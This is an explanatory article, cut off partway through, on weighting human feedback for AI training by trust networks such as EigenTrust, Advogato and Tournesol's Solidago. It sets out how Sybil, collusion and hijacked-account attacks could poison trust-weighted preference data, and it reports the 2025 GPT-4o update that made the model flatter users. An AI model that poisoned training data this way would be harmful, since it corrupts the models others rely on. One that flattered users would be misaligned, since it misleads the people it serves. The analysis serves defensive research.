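# Weighting human feedback by trust networks when training AI, and how such weighting can be manipulated

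## Whose judgments count in preference data today

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads a question and two or more answers from a language model, then picks the best one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices, called preference data, and adjusts the model to write more answers of the kind people picked. The judges may be paid annotators, volunteers or chatbot users, and AI models now do part of the judging too.

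Judges disagree, so someone has to decide how much each one's choices count. The usual practice does not weight judges individually. Under a proposal called trust-network weighting, people state whom they trust, an algorithm related to PageRank (Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links between them) turns those statements into a score for each person, and the choices of highly trusted people count for more in training.

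### From a choice to a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield six and nine yield 36. The researchers dropped ties. The ranking data covered about 33,000 prompts.

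Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The common one, according to the review *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a number r, its reward, and makes the chance that a judge prefers answer a to answer b depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

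$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance. A lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

The rewards come from a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single number for a prompt x and an answer y. Training adjusts its parameters θ until the recorded choices look as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, where y_w is the answer the judge preferred and y_l the one the judge rejected:

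$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer well above the preferred one. Ouyang and colleagues also averaged over the pairs within each prompt, so that a ranking of nine answers did not outweigh a ranking of four. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model. It keeps the same loss but replaces each reward with a multiple of the logarithm of a ratio, which is the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a frozen reference copy.

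Giving judges unequal influence takes one more symbol. If D_j is the set of comparisons from judge j, and w_j is that judge's weight, the loss becomes

$$L_w(\theta) = -\sum_j w_j \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in D_j} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Setting every w_j to 1 gives back the ordinary loss.

Suppose ten judges compare the same two answers to a request for criticism of a poem, and six prefer the blunt answer while four prefer the gentle one. If d is the reward of the blunt answer minus the reward of the gentle one, and B and G are the total weights of the judges who prefer the blunt and gentle answers, then the loss is −B log σ(d) − G log σ(−d). It is smallest when σ(d) = B/(B+G), or d = ln(B/G).

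| Weight of each judge | B | G | d | Learned as better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 6 | 4 | +0.41 | blunt |
| 1.5 for the four who prefer gentle | 6 | 6 | 0 | neither |
| 2 for the four who prefer gentle | 6 | 8 | −0.29 | gentle |

No judge has changed their mind between the first row and the last.

The reinforcement learning stage can then magnify a small lead in reward. With a drift penalty of strength β, the optimal model multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(d/β), where d is the lead. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, which means a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds by several hundred million. That figure is not a realistic estimate, because real training stops well short of the optimum and a real reward model has to fit thousands of prompts with the same parameters. Still, a 60–40 split among judges need not produce a 60–40 split in the model's answers,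 so which side the weights favor matters more than the table suggests.

### Equal weights are not neutral

The last row of the table can also result from some judges submitting more comparisons than others, without any weights. If each of the four judges who like the gentle answer submits two comparisons and each of the other six submits one, the totals are again 6 and 8. Stanford University's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* calls this volume-weighted aggregation. Its running example is an AI assistant trained on past reviews for a large conference, where the people who write the most reviews tend to be senior, work at top institutions and speak English natively. Counting each person equally removes that tilt but makes the estimate noisier, because people who supplied very little data count as much as those who supplied a lot.

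Real data can be this lopsided. Fifty-six contractors supplied demonstrations and comparisons for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, and the top five supplied around half of the total. The effective number of judges (one divided by the sum of the squared shares) is therefore at most about 18.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documentation of six model families from five companies, quotes Anthropic's researchers on how they chose crowdworkers in 2022. They kept the most prolific workers and did not filter on agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They then treated all comparisons as binary and gave them equal weight, so a worker's influence depended only on how many comparisons the worker contributed.

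Developers also influence preference data earlier, when they decide whom to hire. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers then made a subjective final choice. In an anonymous survey that 19 of the contractors answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model was aligned to the preferences of these labelers and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, and they did not present either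 group as the right source of preferences.

The screening may not have changed much. Screened labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while an unscreened group from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time. Both groups preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate. When the researchers trained reward models on four fifths of the labelers, accuracy fell only from 72.4% on those labelers to 69.6% on the rest. All the labelers were recruited through the same two channels, however, so the results can't be generalized to the public.

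*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, gives another reason to doubt simple filtering. On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers about 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On this task, leaving out the workers with poorer agreement did not help, but taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Pooling is expensive, so most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one of the roughly 40 contractors. With a single label per comparison, a developer mostly cannot see where labelers disagree.

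Crude weighting by person has been around since the start. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI kept a running estimate of each labeler's reliability, based on test items mixed in with the real ones, and the project discarded data from low-quality workers, in effect giving them a weight of zero. Ouyang and colleagues went further in a remark on future work, suggesting that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, one might want to give more weight to labelers from that group.

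### What laboratories disclose

Most of the public information about annotators is old. Chalkidis found that the details come mainly from the first papers in each model family, and that later reports concentrate on benchmark results and new capabilities. OpenAI published nothing further on how it selects annotators after InstructGPT. Google's Gemini reports contain no information on how annotators are trained or screened. Meta's Llama 2 report describes about 1.4 million comparisons and a loss that uses a larger reward margin when the annotator's preference was stronger. The loss doesn't account for who made the comparison, and the report doesn't give the number or background of Meta's annotators.

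*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40 out of 100, down from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The entry on Anthropic is a fair example of how much a reader can learn. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists labeling services, paid contractors and consenting users among the sources of data for the Claude 4 models, and says that workers on data platforms do "preference selection" among other tasks. Anthropic withheld the vendors' names as proprietary, and the assessors found no disclosure of current instructions or pay.

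Users also supply feedback. Anthropic confirms in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, that preference data went into reinforcement learning. It adds that it may train on chats when users submit feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise allow it, and on data from employees' use of internal models. Collection has been the default since September 2025. Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic may now train on chats unless the user switches this off, and may still process explicitly submitted feedback after that.

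None of these documents gives the share of each source. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how concentrated the influence over any leading model's preference data is.

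### User ratings and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Shifting influence from one group of judges to another can change how a model behaves. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

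The two groups of judges had disagreed before the launch. The small sample of users who tried the new model liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. The company sided with the users and launched the model, but began a full rollback on April 28 and afterwards described the launch as "the wrong call". Part of its remedy was to change the weights again. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public account, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

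This evidence is limited because the update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. The weights also applied to whole signals, whereas a trust network would assign them to individual people. Ordinary users pressed a button when they liked an answer, and no one was attacking the system, so trust weights would have helped only if the more trusted users had been harder to flatter.

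### The proposal

Weighting by network trust starts from vouches, explicit statements by one account that another is genuine or trustworthy. These form a trust network, a directed graph with a link from each person to those they trust. The algorithm then recursively applies the principle, stated in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026), that one party's evaluation of another counts in proportion to the evaluator's own reputation. PageRank and EigenTrust, a related algorithm for file-sharing networks, both work this way. The resulting score, or some function of it, becomes w_j in the weighted loss. *Solidago* (2022), a system for scoring items collaboratively, already turns trust scores into voting power.

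A developer could also learn the weights from the comparisons, as *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) does for reinforcement learning from several experts. The method jointly fits one shared reward function and a trust value for each expert. The trust value rises when the expert's choices agree with the current reward, shrinks toward zero when they look random, and turns negative when they consistently oppose it. If the value is negative, the method reverses that expert's choices and learns from the reversed versions. This makes sense when a correct answer exists and some experts are faulty or hostile, but much less sense for the poem. From the comparisons alone, four people who reliably prefer gentle criticism look just like four saboteurs, and the method could end up counting their votes for the blunt answer.

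A trust network weights judges by who vouches for them rather than by what they pick, so someone with unusual taste keeps their weight as long as others vouch for them. This is the main attraction of the idea for feedback from the general public, where a developer cannot interview every judge. But it assumes that people vouch for those with good judgment, and they may instead vouch for friends, allies or the famous.

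No AI laboratory has disclosed that it weights people's feedback by network trust, but laboratories publish so little about their annotators that this is weak evidence of what they do in private. The closest published method is *EigenBench* (2025), in which AI models judge one another's behavior and EigenTrust converts the judgments into a score for how well each model fits a set of values. *EigenBench* uses these scores to rank the models and involves no training on human feedback.

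Once trust gives people influence over a widely used model, some will try to fake it. In a Sybil attack, one person or organisation gains influence by running many fake identities. In collusion, the holders of separate accounts coordinate to raise each other's standing or force an outcome. Attackers can use either method to poison training data, which means adding hostile examples to change a model's behavior. An attacker can manipulate unweighted data from an open website with enough accounts and clicks. If the data is weighted by trust, the accounts also need links from people who are already trusted in the network. How hard those links are to get depends on how trust passes along them.

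## How trust spreads through a network and becomes a score

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced EigenTrust, the best-known algorithm for computing trust scores. It was designed for peer-to-peer file sharing, where people download files from strangers' computers and some of those strangers share fakes. Each computer, or peer, records how its own downloads went, and EigenTrust combines these records into one score per peer. To weight human feedback for AI training, a developer would replace the peers with people and the download records with vouches. Solidago uses a related algorithm called LipschiTrust.

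### From local trust to a global score

The algorithm starts from local trust. Peer i counts its satisfactory downloads from peer j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives a number s_ij. It then turns these numbers into shares:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik}, 0)}$$

This step, called normalisation, gives each peer exactly one unit of trust to distribute, so that a malicious peer cannot outweigh everyone else by reporting enormous trust in its accomplices. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation loses some information. A peer that has sent i ten fake files gets a zero, and so does a peer that i has never dealt with. If i gives two peers equal shares, the shares do not show whether i rates both as excellent or both as mediocre.

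Next, i asks the peers it trusts for their opinions and weights each opinion by its trust in the peer who gave it. Its trust in k through these peers is the sum of c_ij c_jk over all j. This is the same as multiplying i's row of shares by C, the matrix of all the shares. Multiplying by C again brings in the opinions of friends of friends, and so on. If the network is well enough connected, the result after enough rounds no longer depends on which peer asked. It is the principal left eigenvector of C, which gives the algorithm its name.

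Real networks are often not well enough connected, and a group whose members trust only one another would keep all the trust that reached it. So Kamvar and colleagues added a restart. They picked a few peers to trust from the start, here called seeds, and returned a fixed fraction a of all trust to them in every round:

$$t^{(n+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{\top} t^{(n)} + a\,p$$

Here t lists everyone's scores, and p divides one unit equally among the seeds. A peer that trusts nobody passes all its trust to the seeds. The restart guarantees that the scores converge. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, they converged in fewer than ten rounds.

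The same equation describes a random walk through the network. At each step, the walker jumps back to a seed with probability a, and otherwise follows a trust link chosen in proportion to the shares. A peer's score is the fraction of time the walker spends at that peer. Kamvar and colleagues compared this to PageRank's "random surfer", who clicks from one web page to another. PageRank splits a page's influence equally among its links, whereas EigenTrust splits a peer's influence according to how much that peer trusts each of the others.

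Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, uses an equivalent version in which each walk begins at a seed, stops with a fixed probability at every page it visits, and adds to the score of the page where it stops. In the notation above,

$$t = a \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-a)^k \,(C^{\top})^k\, p$$

A person's score therefore adds up every chain of vouches that leads to them from a seed, with long chains counting for less. According to Levien's *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004), the original PageRank paper suggests a stopping probability of 0.15, which makes the average walk 5.67 links long. A probability of 0.2 makes the average four links. Shorter walks are harder to exploit, but walks that are too short rarely reach honest people far from the seeds.

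### Four people and one seed

Suppose A is the seed. A trusts B and C equally, B trusts C and D equally, and C and D each trust only A. The restart probability is 0.2, so each person passes on 80% of their score:

- B gets half of what A passes on, so B = 0.4A.
- C gets the other half of A's and half of B's, so C = 0.4A + 0.4B = 0.56A.
- D gets the other half of B's, so D = 0.4B = 0.16A.

The scores add up to 1, so 2.12A = 1 and A = 0.472. A computer handling millions of people would not solve the equations this way. It would start with all the trust at the seed and repeat the update:

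| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.208 | 0.240 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.472 | 0.188 | 0.264 | 0.076 |
| Limit | 0.472 | 0.189 | 0.264 | 0.075 |

A trusts B and C equally, but C scores higher than B because B also trusts C. If the scores serve as weights, the effective number of judges is 3.0 rather than 4.

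Now let the four compare the blunt and the gentle criticism of the poem. A and D prefer the blunt answer, B and C the gentle one. The next table keeps every vouch and every opinion fixed and moves only the seed:

| Seed | A | B | C | D | Weight for blunt (A + D) | Learned as better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.472 | 0.189 | 0.264 | 0.075 | 0.547 | blunt |
| B | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.249 | 0.128 | 0.430 | gentle |
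| C | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.411 | 0.060 | 0.438 | gentle |
| D | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.211 | 0.260 | 0.638 | blunt |
| All four equally | 0.382 | 0.203 | 0.284 | 0.131 | 0.513 | blunt |

With a single seed, the seed's own side wins every time, though the effect would usually be smaller in a network of more than four people. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, the seeds had above-average scores but rarely the highest. Someone still has to choose the seeds. Kamvar and colleagues suggested a very small number, such as the network's designers, and stressed that no seed may belong to a malicious group, but they left open how best to choose. That gap is tolerable in file sharing, where nearly everyone agrees on what a working file is. In AI feedback, however, honest seeds could still have unusual tastes, and so could the people they know.

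### Results from simulated file sharing

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated network with 60 ordinary good peers and three seeds. They added malicious peers, up to 70% of the network, and linked each one to the ten best-connected peers to give it a strong position. Good peers also passed on a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. Each peer chose download sources at random in proportion to their trust scores, except for a 10% chance of choosing a source with a score of zero, so that newcomers could build a reputation.

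When the malicious peers worked separately and served only fakes, about 10% of all downloads were bad. They then colluded by forming a ring in which each peer gave all its trust to the next. With 40% of peers malicious, about 87% of downloads were bad without trust scores and about 10% with them, so colluding gained them almost nothing. Kamvar and colleagues credit the seeds for this result, and report that without them such a ring greatly raises its members' scores.

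The ring failed because hardly any trust entered it from outside, and attackers who earned some from good peers did better. In one test, 20 malicious peers among 53 good ones served real files part of the time. They did the most damage when half their files were real, which made 28% of all downloads fake. In another test, some malicious peers acted as spies, serving only real files and giving all their trust to accomplices who served only fakes. For 500 real uploads, the spies' group achieved about 5,000 fake downloads, roughly twice as many as the peers in the first test did with the same number of real uploads. The spies go undetected because they never serve fakes themselves and EigenTrust doesn't lower a peer's score for vouching badly. EigenTrust also doesn't address a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred files. The equivalent in preference data would be a judge who answers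 honestly 99 times and then submits one hostile comparison.

These results only partly apply to AI feedback. A downloader soon finds out whether a file is fake, so in the simulation the good peers based their trust on experience they could check. People who vouch for a judge of AI answers usually have much less evidence to rely on.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 20 good peers and no attackers, in which everyone downloaded from the available source with the highest score. One peer pulled ahead, received more requests, earned more trust from them and was on course to serve almost every request it could answer. A different peer pulled ahead in each run, so the outcome depended much on luck. When peers instead chose sources in proportion to their scores, the busiest one handled about 8% of requests. A developer who gave work only to the highest-scoring judges could set off the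 same loop, if people vouch for judges whose work they have seen.

### What to do with distrust

EigenTrust makes little use of bad experiences. Suppose B comes to distrust D in the four-person network. Normalisation turns B's negative rating into a zero, so B's whole unit of trust goes to C, and D's score falls to zero because nobody else trusted D. If A had also trusted D, D would still have received A's support, and B's negative rating would not have reduced it.

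Entering distrust as a negative number causes problems. In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) point out that a random walk can't follow a link with negative probability, and that the principal eigenvector may no longer consist of real numbers. Adding a constant to every rating makes them all positive but distorts the meaning of a zero. A chain of distrust is also ambiguous. If I distrust you and you distrust a third person, I might trust that person because you don't, or strongly distrust them because even you do. Multiplying the negative numbers assumes the first reading, and some loops of links then imply that a person distrusts themselves.

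Guha and colleagues compared the options on data from Epinions, a review site whose members could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. The site paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, which led many to game the system. Partly for that reason, it added distrust about six months after launch. The data included 131,829 users and 841,372 links, 85% of which expressed trust. The researchers hid one link at a time and used 81 combinations of methods to predict it from the rest.

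The best combination let trust travel along many links but distrust only one. If people I trust distrust someone, I discount that person, but the distrust spreads no further. This method was wrong 14.7% of the time on a balanced sample, where always guessing "trust" would be wrong half the time. With the other settings unchanged, the error was 18.0% whether distrust was ignored or allowed to travel as far as trust. The advantage did not hold for every combination, and using distrust made predictions worse in some that followed only direct chains of trust. The test measured how well a method predicted whom people would say they trusted, and people can be wrong about whom to trust.

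The researchers were also surprised to find that chains of trust were not essential. If two people trust the same person, each can adopt the other's remaining trust links, and this rule alone did about as well as following chains.

Later work has not settled on how to treat distrust. Most ranking methods ignore negative links or set them to zero, according to *A Survey of Signed Network Mining in Social Media* (2015), although some reroute the random walk to avoid them. *A Framework of Algorithms* (2012) warns that deleting negative links can produce poor rankings, and that PageTrust, a method that keeps them, may never converge. *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2010) extends the PageRank equations and provides an efficient algorithm. One-step distrust looks like the safest choice for a developer because it is simple and has some evidence behind it,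 but it would also let a well-connected group lower the scores of judges it dislikes.

### Limiting the flow of trust: Advogato

*Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) described a trust metric based on network flow for checking who owns an encryption key. Advogato, a community website for free-software developers that Levien launched in November 1999, also treated trust as a flow with limited capacity. Its members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the results decided, among other things, who could post articles on the front page.

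Trust flows out from a seed that Levien built into the software. Each account has a capacity that shrinks with its distance from the seed. Ruderman gives the site's values as 800 for the seed, 200 for accounts one or two steps away, 50 for those three steps away, and smaller values further out. An account that receives flow uses one unit, which counts as acceptance, and can pass the rest of its capacity to the accounts it has certified. The algorithm finds the flow that accepts as many accounts as possible. It runs once for each level of certification, and each run ignores certifications below that level.

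If an attacker fools a member with a capacity of 50 into certifying a fake account, at most 49 fakes can get in through that member, however many the attacker creates. PageRank has a similar protection, because adding accounts behind the recipient of a link divides the trust that passes along the link but doesn't increase it. Levien calls this the bottleneck property and conjectures that every attack-resistant trust metric has it.

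Advogato's main limitation is that it cannot rank people finely, because an account is either in or out at each level. This might be an advantage in AI feedback, because all accepted judges could count equally and the effective number of judges would equal the number accepted. However, the method needs the whole network at once, and a new vouch between two members can push out a third. Two people with exactly the same vouchers can also get different results, which cannot happen with PageRank.

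Ruderman also found a flaw in the security proof, which limits the number of fakes by the capacities of the fooled accounts. Those capacities can rise during the attack. In his example, an attacker fools one account with a capacity of 400 and 400 remote accounts with a capacity of 1 each. Based on these capacities, the limit would be 399 fakes. But the attacker gets the first account to certify one of his own, which then certifies the 400 remote accounts. This brings them close to the seed, which raises their capacity to 25 each and lets in up to 9,999 fakes. In a later post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Ruderman adds that the attacker's gain can grow with the square of the effort.

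For PageRank, he proved a bound that does not have this problem. If none of the seeds is fake, the fake accounts' total score is at most (1/p − 1) times the total score that the fooled accounts had before the attack, where p is the stopping probability. At p = 0.2, the factor is four. An attacker could still gain a lot of influence by fooling a few prominent people, because the bound rises with the fooled accounts' scores.

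Levien reported that Advogato, with more than 1,000 active accounts, had very little spam or trolling, and called this strong anecdotal evidence. The members' vouches were less reliable. Someone opened an account called "rms" and claimed to be Richard Stallman, a leader of the free-software movement. By December 2004, 288 members had certified it as a Master, the fourth-highest count on the site. At least one was fairly sure that it was not Stallman but certified it anyway, as a tribute. Limiting the flow of trust does not help when hundreds of real members choose to vouch for a fake. In the book chapter *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics* (2009), Levien concluded that Advogato's metrics had met their goals, but that good results depend on matching the calculation's assumptions to the real site.

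### Personal scores and the objections to EigenKarma

The table of moving seeds can also be read as four personal points of view, where each person is the seed of their own calculation and sees the scores it gives everyone else. Advogato had a similar feature for filtering members' diaries, with each reader as the seed. Ruderman noticed that it encouraged members to certify people with interesting diaries rather than competent developers. If a vouch affects what a person sees as well as who gets influence, people may vouch for reasons the system's developer doesn't expect.

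Levien also designed a version that passes opinions directly along trust links. To rate a song for a listener, it takes a random walk along these links from the listener until it reaches someone who has rated the song, so the nearest trusted opinions count most. Advogato began running Levien's general-purpose engine for such data in July 2002, according to his *Attack Resistant Trust Metric Metadata HOWTO* (2002).

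A more recent attempt at personal scores is *EigenKarma* (2023), a prototype by volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development. It builds a trust network from upvotes. When a user upvotes a post, a little of their trust goes to its author, and from there to the people the author has upvoted. Fake upvotes, however many, don't change the scores a reader sees if that reader's network doesn't include the fake accounts. The volunteers tried it in a few online communities. Readers of the proposal raised objections that apply almost unchanged to AI feedback.

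The most basic objection was that liking someone's post is different from trusting their judgment. One reader often liked posts by people whose own likes seemed poor, and added that most votes come from people who seldom post and so would have little chance to earn trust. Others noted that trust in someone's mathematics shouldn't extend to their religion. Those speaking for the project agreed that how the two kinds of trust are related was an open question, but argued from experience that people who share low-quality material tend to write it too. They were testing several kinds of upvote so that voters could specify whether they trusted someone as a programmer or as a researcher. That would help, but it would mean more work for every voter.

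Prolific writers also gain an advantage. Suppose a user upvotes 20 of one author's 200 posts and all five of another's. Normalisation gives the first author 80% of the user's trust and the second 20%, although the user thinks more of the second. Averaging upvotes per post doesn't solve this, because an author with five good posts out of five would then score the same as one with 50 out of 50. One reader suggested capping the number of upvotes that can count toward any one author.

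Another worry was that people would game karma once it mattered more. The reply was that anyone who wants your trust has to do things you find valuable. The file-sharing simulations count against this, since the spies did such things and then passed the trust they earned to their accomplices. A reader proposed giving trust to people who had upvoted the same posts earlier, much like the rule that worked on Epinions, but a bot could collect a lot of trust by upvoting everything.

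The scores can also reveal people's voting histories. A new account that upvotes one person sees scores close to the ones that person sees, which show whom that person trusts. The project's side conceded that an attacker could use this to find a trusted person worth compromising. They knew of ways to make the leak harder to exploit but not to eliminate it, so people would have to opt in. An AI laboratory could keep its scores secret, but then judges and outsiders could not check them.

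Critics also feared that newcomers, whom nobody trusts yet, would stay invisible. Some readers saw this partly as a benefit, because a sudden crowd of new users or bots could not take over a community. They suggested an unfiltered page, or extra visibility for new people. EigenTrust's 10% allowance for newcomers serves the same purpose. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with thousands of fake identities could fill this allowance and crowd out honest newcomers.

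The last objection was that people upvote what they agree with, see more of it and drift into closed groups. The proposal's author replied that people who are good at choosing whom to trust would cut their links to such groups. He or she also doubted that such bubbles were a massive problem in the communities likely to adopt the system, and guessed that upvotes would encourage less tribal behavior than public likes do. Neither side had measurements, but one critic proposed checking whether opinions on heated topics became more polarized after a site adopted the scores. That test seems sensible for preference data too.

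Personal scores suit a news feed better than the training of a single AI model, because every reader can have a different feed but the model needs one weight per judge. Averaging everyone's personal scores would give one weight per judge, but it is mathematically the same as making every account a seed, as in the last row of the table. Levien showed that this is not attack-resistant, because anyone can create more accounts. When a reader complained that personal scores would hide what a community values, the proposer suggested computing them from the moderators' point of view; in AI training, the developer would choose those moderators.

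## From trust scores to votes: the Solidago system

Solidago is probably the most complete working system for turning trust scores into votes. It picks its seeds by email address. Since September 2023, it has scored YouTube videos on the website Tournesol, where volunteers compare two videos and say which one should be recommended more widely, and by how much. Solidago combines their answers into one public score per video.

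Comparing two videos has the same form as comparing two AI answers, so Tournesol is the closest thing to a field test of trust-weighted preference data. The main difference is that Tournesol only needs scores for videos that someone has compared, while an AI developer needs a reward model that can score answers nobody has seen.

Tournesol's *Pipeline*, part of the software's documentation, lists six steps and their default settings:

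| Step | What it does | Main default |
|---|---|---|
| Trust propagation | Computes a trust score for each account | Seeds start at 0.8 |
| Preference learning | Fits separate video scores for each person | A generalised Bradley-Terry model |
| Voting rights | Sets how much each person counts on each video | Untrusted accounts get a limited minimum vote |
| Scaling | Puts everyone's scores on a common scale | Up to 100 active users serve as the reference |
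| Aggregation | Combines the personal scores for each video | A regularised 20th percentile |
| Post-processing | Fits the results into a readable range | −100 to 100 |

Solidago applies weights at a later stage than the weighted loss for reward models does. It first estimates what each person thinks of each video, using only that person's comparisons, and then weights those estimates. Someone who compares the same video forty times still has one vote on it. This removes much of the extra weight that prolific people get in ordinary preference data, although they still influence more videos.

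### Trust from email addresses and vouches

Tournesol keeps a list of email domains that it considers hard to exploit with fake accounts. A university that gives each member one address is a good candidate, unlike a free webmail service. Anyone who confirms an address at a vetted domain becomes a seed. Others can gain trust through vouches.

The algorithm that spreads the trust, LipschiTrust, is a modified PageRank. If P_v is 0.8 for a seed and 0 for everyone else, and k_u is the number of people u vouches for, the trust score of v is

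$$T_v = \min\Big(1,\; P_v + 0.8 \sum_{u \text{ vouches for } v} \frac{T_u}{k_u + 5}\Big)$$

The computer starts from the seeds and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. The main text of *Solidago* gives a seed's starting trust as 1, but the default is 0.8 in *Trust propagation*, Tournesol's documentation for this step.

The 5 in the denominator comes from the sink, an imaginary account that everyone automatically vouches for and that counts as five people. Tournesol added it so that people would not be discouraged from vouching for more than one person. A person's first vouch passes on a sixth of the trust they have to give, and a second vouch reduces the first one's share to a seventh. Without the sink, the first vouch would pass on all of that trust, and a second would cut the first one's share in half.

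The sink also limits how much trust a vouch passes on. A seed with a score of 0.8 who vouches for one person gives that person about 0.11. Someone without a vetted address would need eight such vouches to reach a seed's score, or 19 if each seed had vouched for ten people, so in practice the email list probably matters more than the vouches.

LipschiTrust also differs from EigenTrust in not fixing the total amount of trust. EigenTrust divides one unit among everybody, so a new seed takes trust away from others. In LipschiTrust, a new seed adds 0.8 of new trust and nobody loses any. Each score is limited to 1, which keeps famous people from accumulating influence. The fake Richard Stallman on Advogato, with 288 certifications, would almost certainly have reached a score of 1 under LipschiTrust and had the same vote as any other fully trusted account.

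A vetted address is evidence that an account belongs to a separate person, but not that the person is a good judge, and people with university addresses are not a random sample of YouTube's viewers. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* raises a similar concern about crowds, citing a dataset of film ratings that could lead to worse suggestions for women because men had supplied more of the ratings. Lê-Nguyên Hoang of Tournesol acknowledged such problems but argued that crowdsourcing was still a sensible replacement for systems that maximise engagement. He may be right about videos, but the alternative for an AI model is usually a group of contractors, and it is less clear that people with vetted addresses would be more representative than contractors.

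### What one account's vouches can do

*Solidago* proves that removing all of one user's vouches changes the trust scores of everyone, added together, by at most four times that user's own trust. The proof is short. Let δ be the sum of the absolute changes in all the scores. The removed vouches carried at most 0.8T_u, where T_u is the user's trust. Everyone whose score changed passes on at most 80% of the change to the people they vouch for, and the limit of 1 can only make changes smaller. So

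$$\delta \le 0.8\,T_u + 0.8\,\delta, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \delta \le \frac{0.8}{1 - 0.8}\,T_u = 4\,T_u$$

The factor of four is the same as in Ruderman's bound for PageRank with a stopping probability of 0.2, because trust that shrinks to 80% at each step behaves like a walk with a 20% chance of stopping at each step. Solidago also caps each score at 1, so no one person's vouches can change total trust by more than 4.

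An attacker can get close to that limit. Suppose someone hijacks an account with a trust score of 1 and uses it to vouch for 1,000 fake accounts, which all vouch for one another. The sink takes very little from accounts that vouch for so many others, so the fakes end up with a total trust of about 3.9. If a fully trusted user instead carelessly vouches for one of those fakes and nobody else, the group gets only about 0.65 in total.

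The theorem limits damage per account, so an attacker who fools many people can still gain a lot of trust. It also doesn't cover the quality of the seeds. An email provider wrongly added to the vetted list could give any number of fake accounts 0.8 trust each, without any vouches.

### The minimum vote

If trust scores served directly as votes, most newcomers without a vetted address would have no influence. Solidago therefore sets each rater's vote on a video to their trust score or a minimum m, whichever is larger.

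The size of m depends on who has rated the video. Solidago adds up the extra weight that the minimum gives people beyond their own trust, and limits this total to 2 plus a tenth of the raters' combined trust:

$$\sum_u \max(m - T_u,\, 0) \;\le\; 2 + 0.1 \sum_u T_u$$

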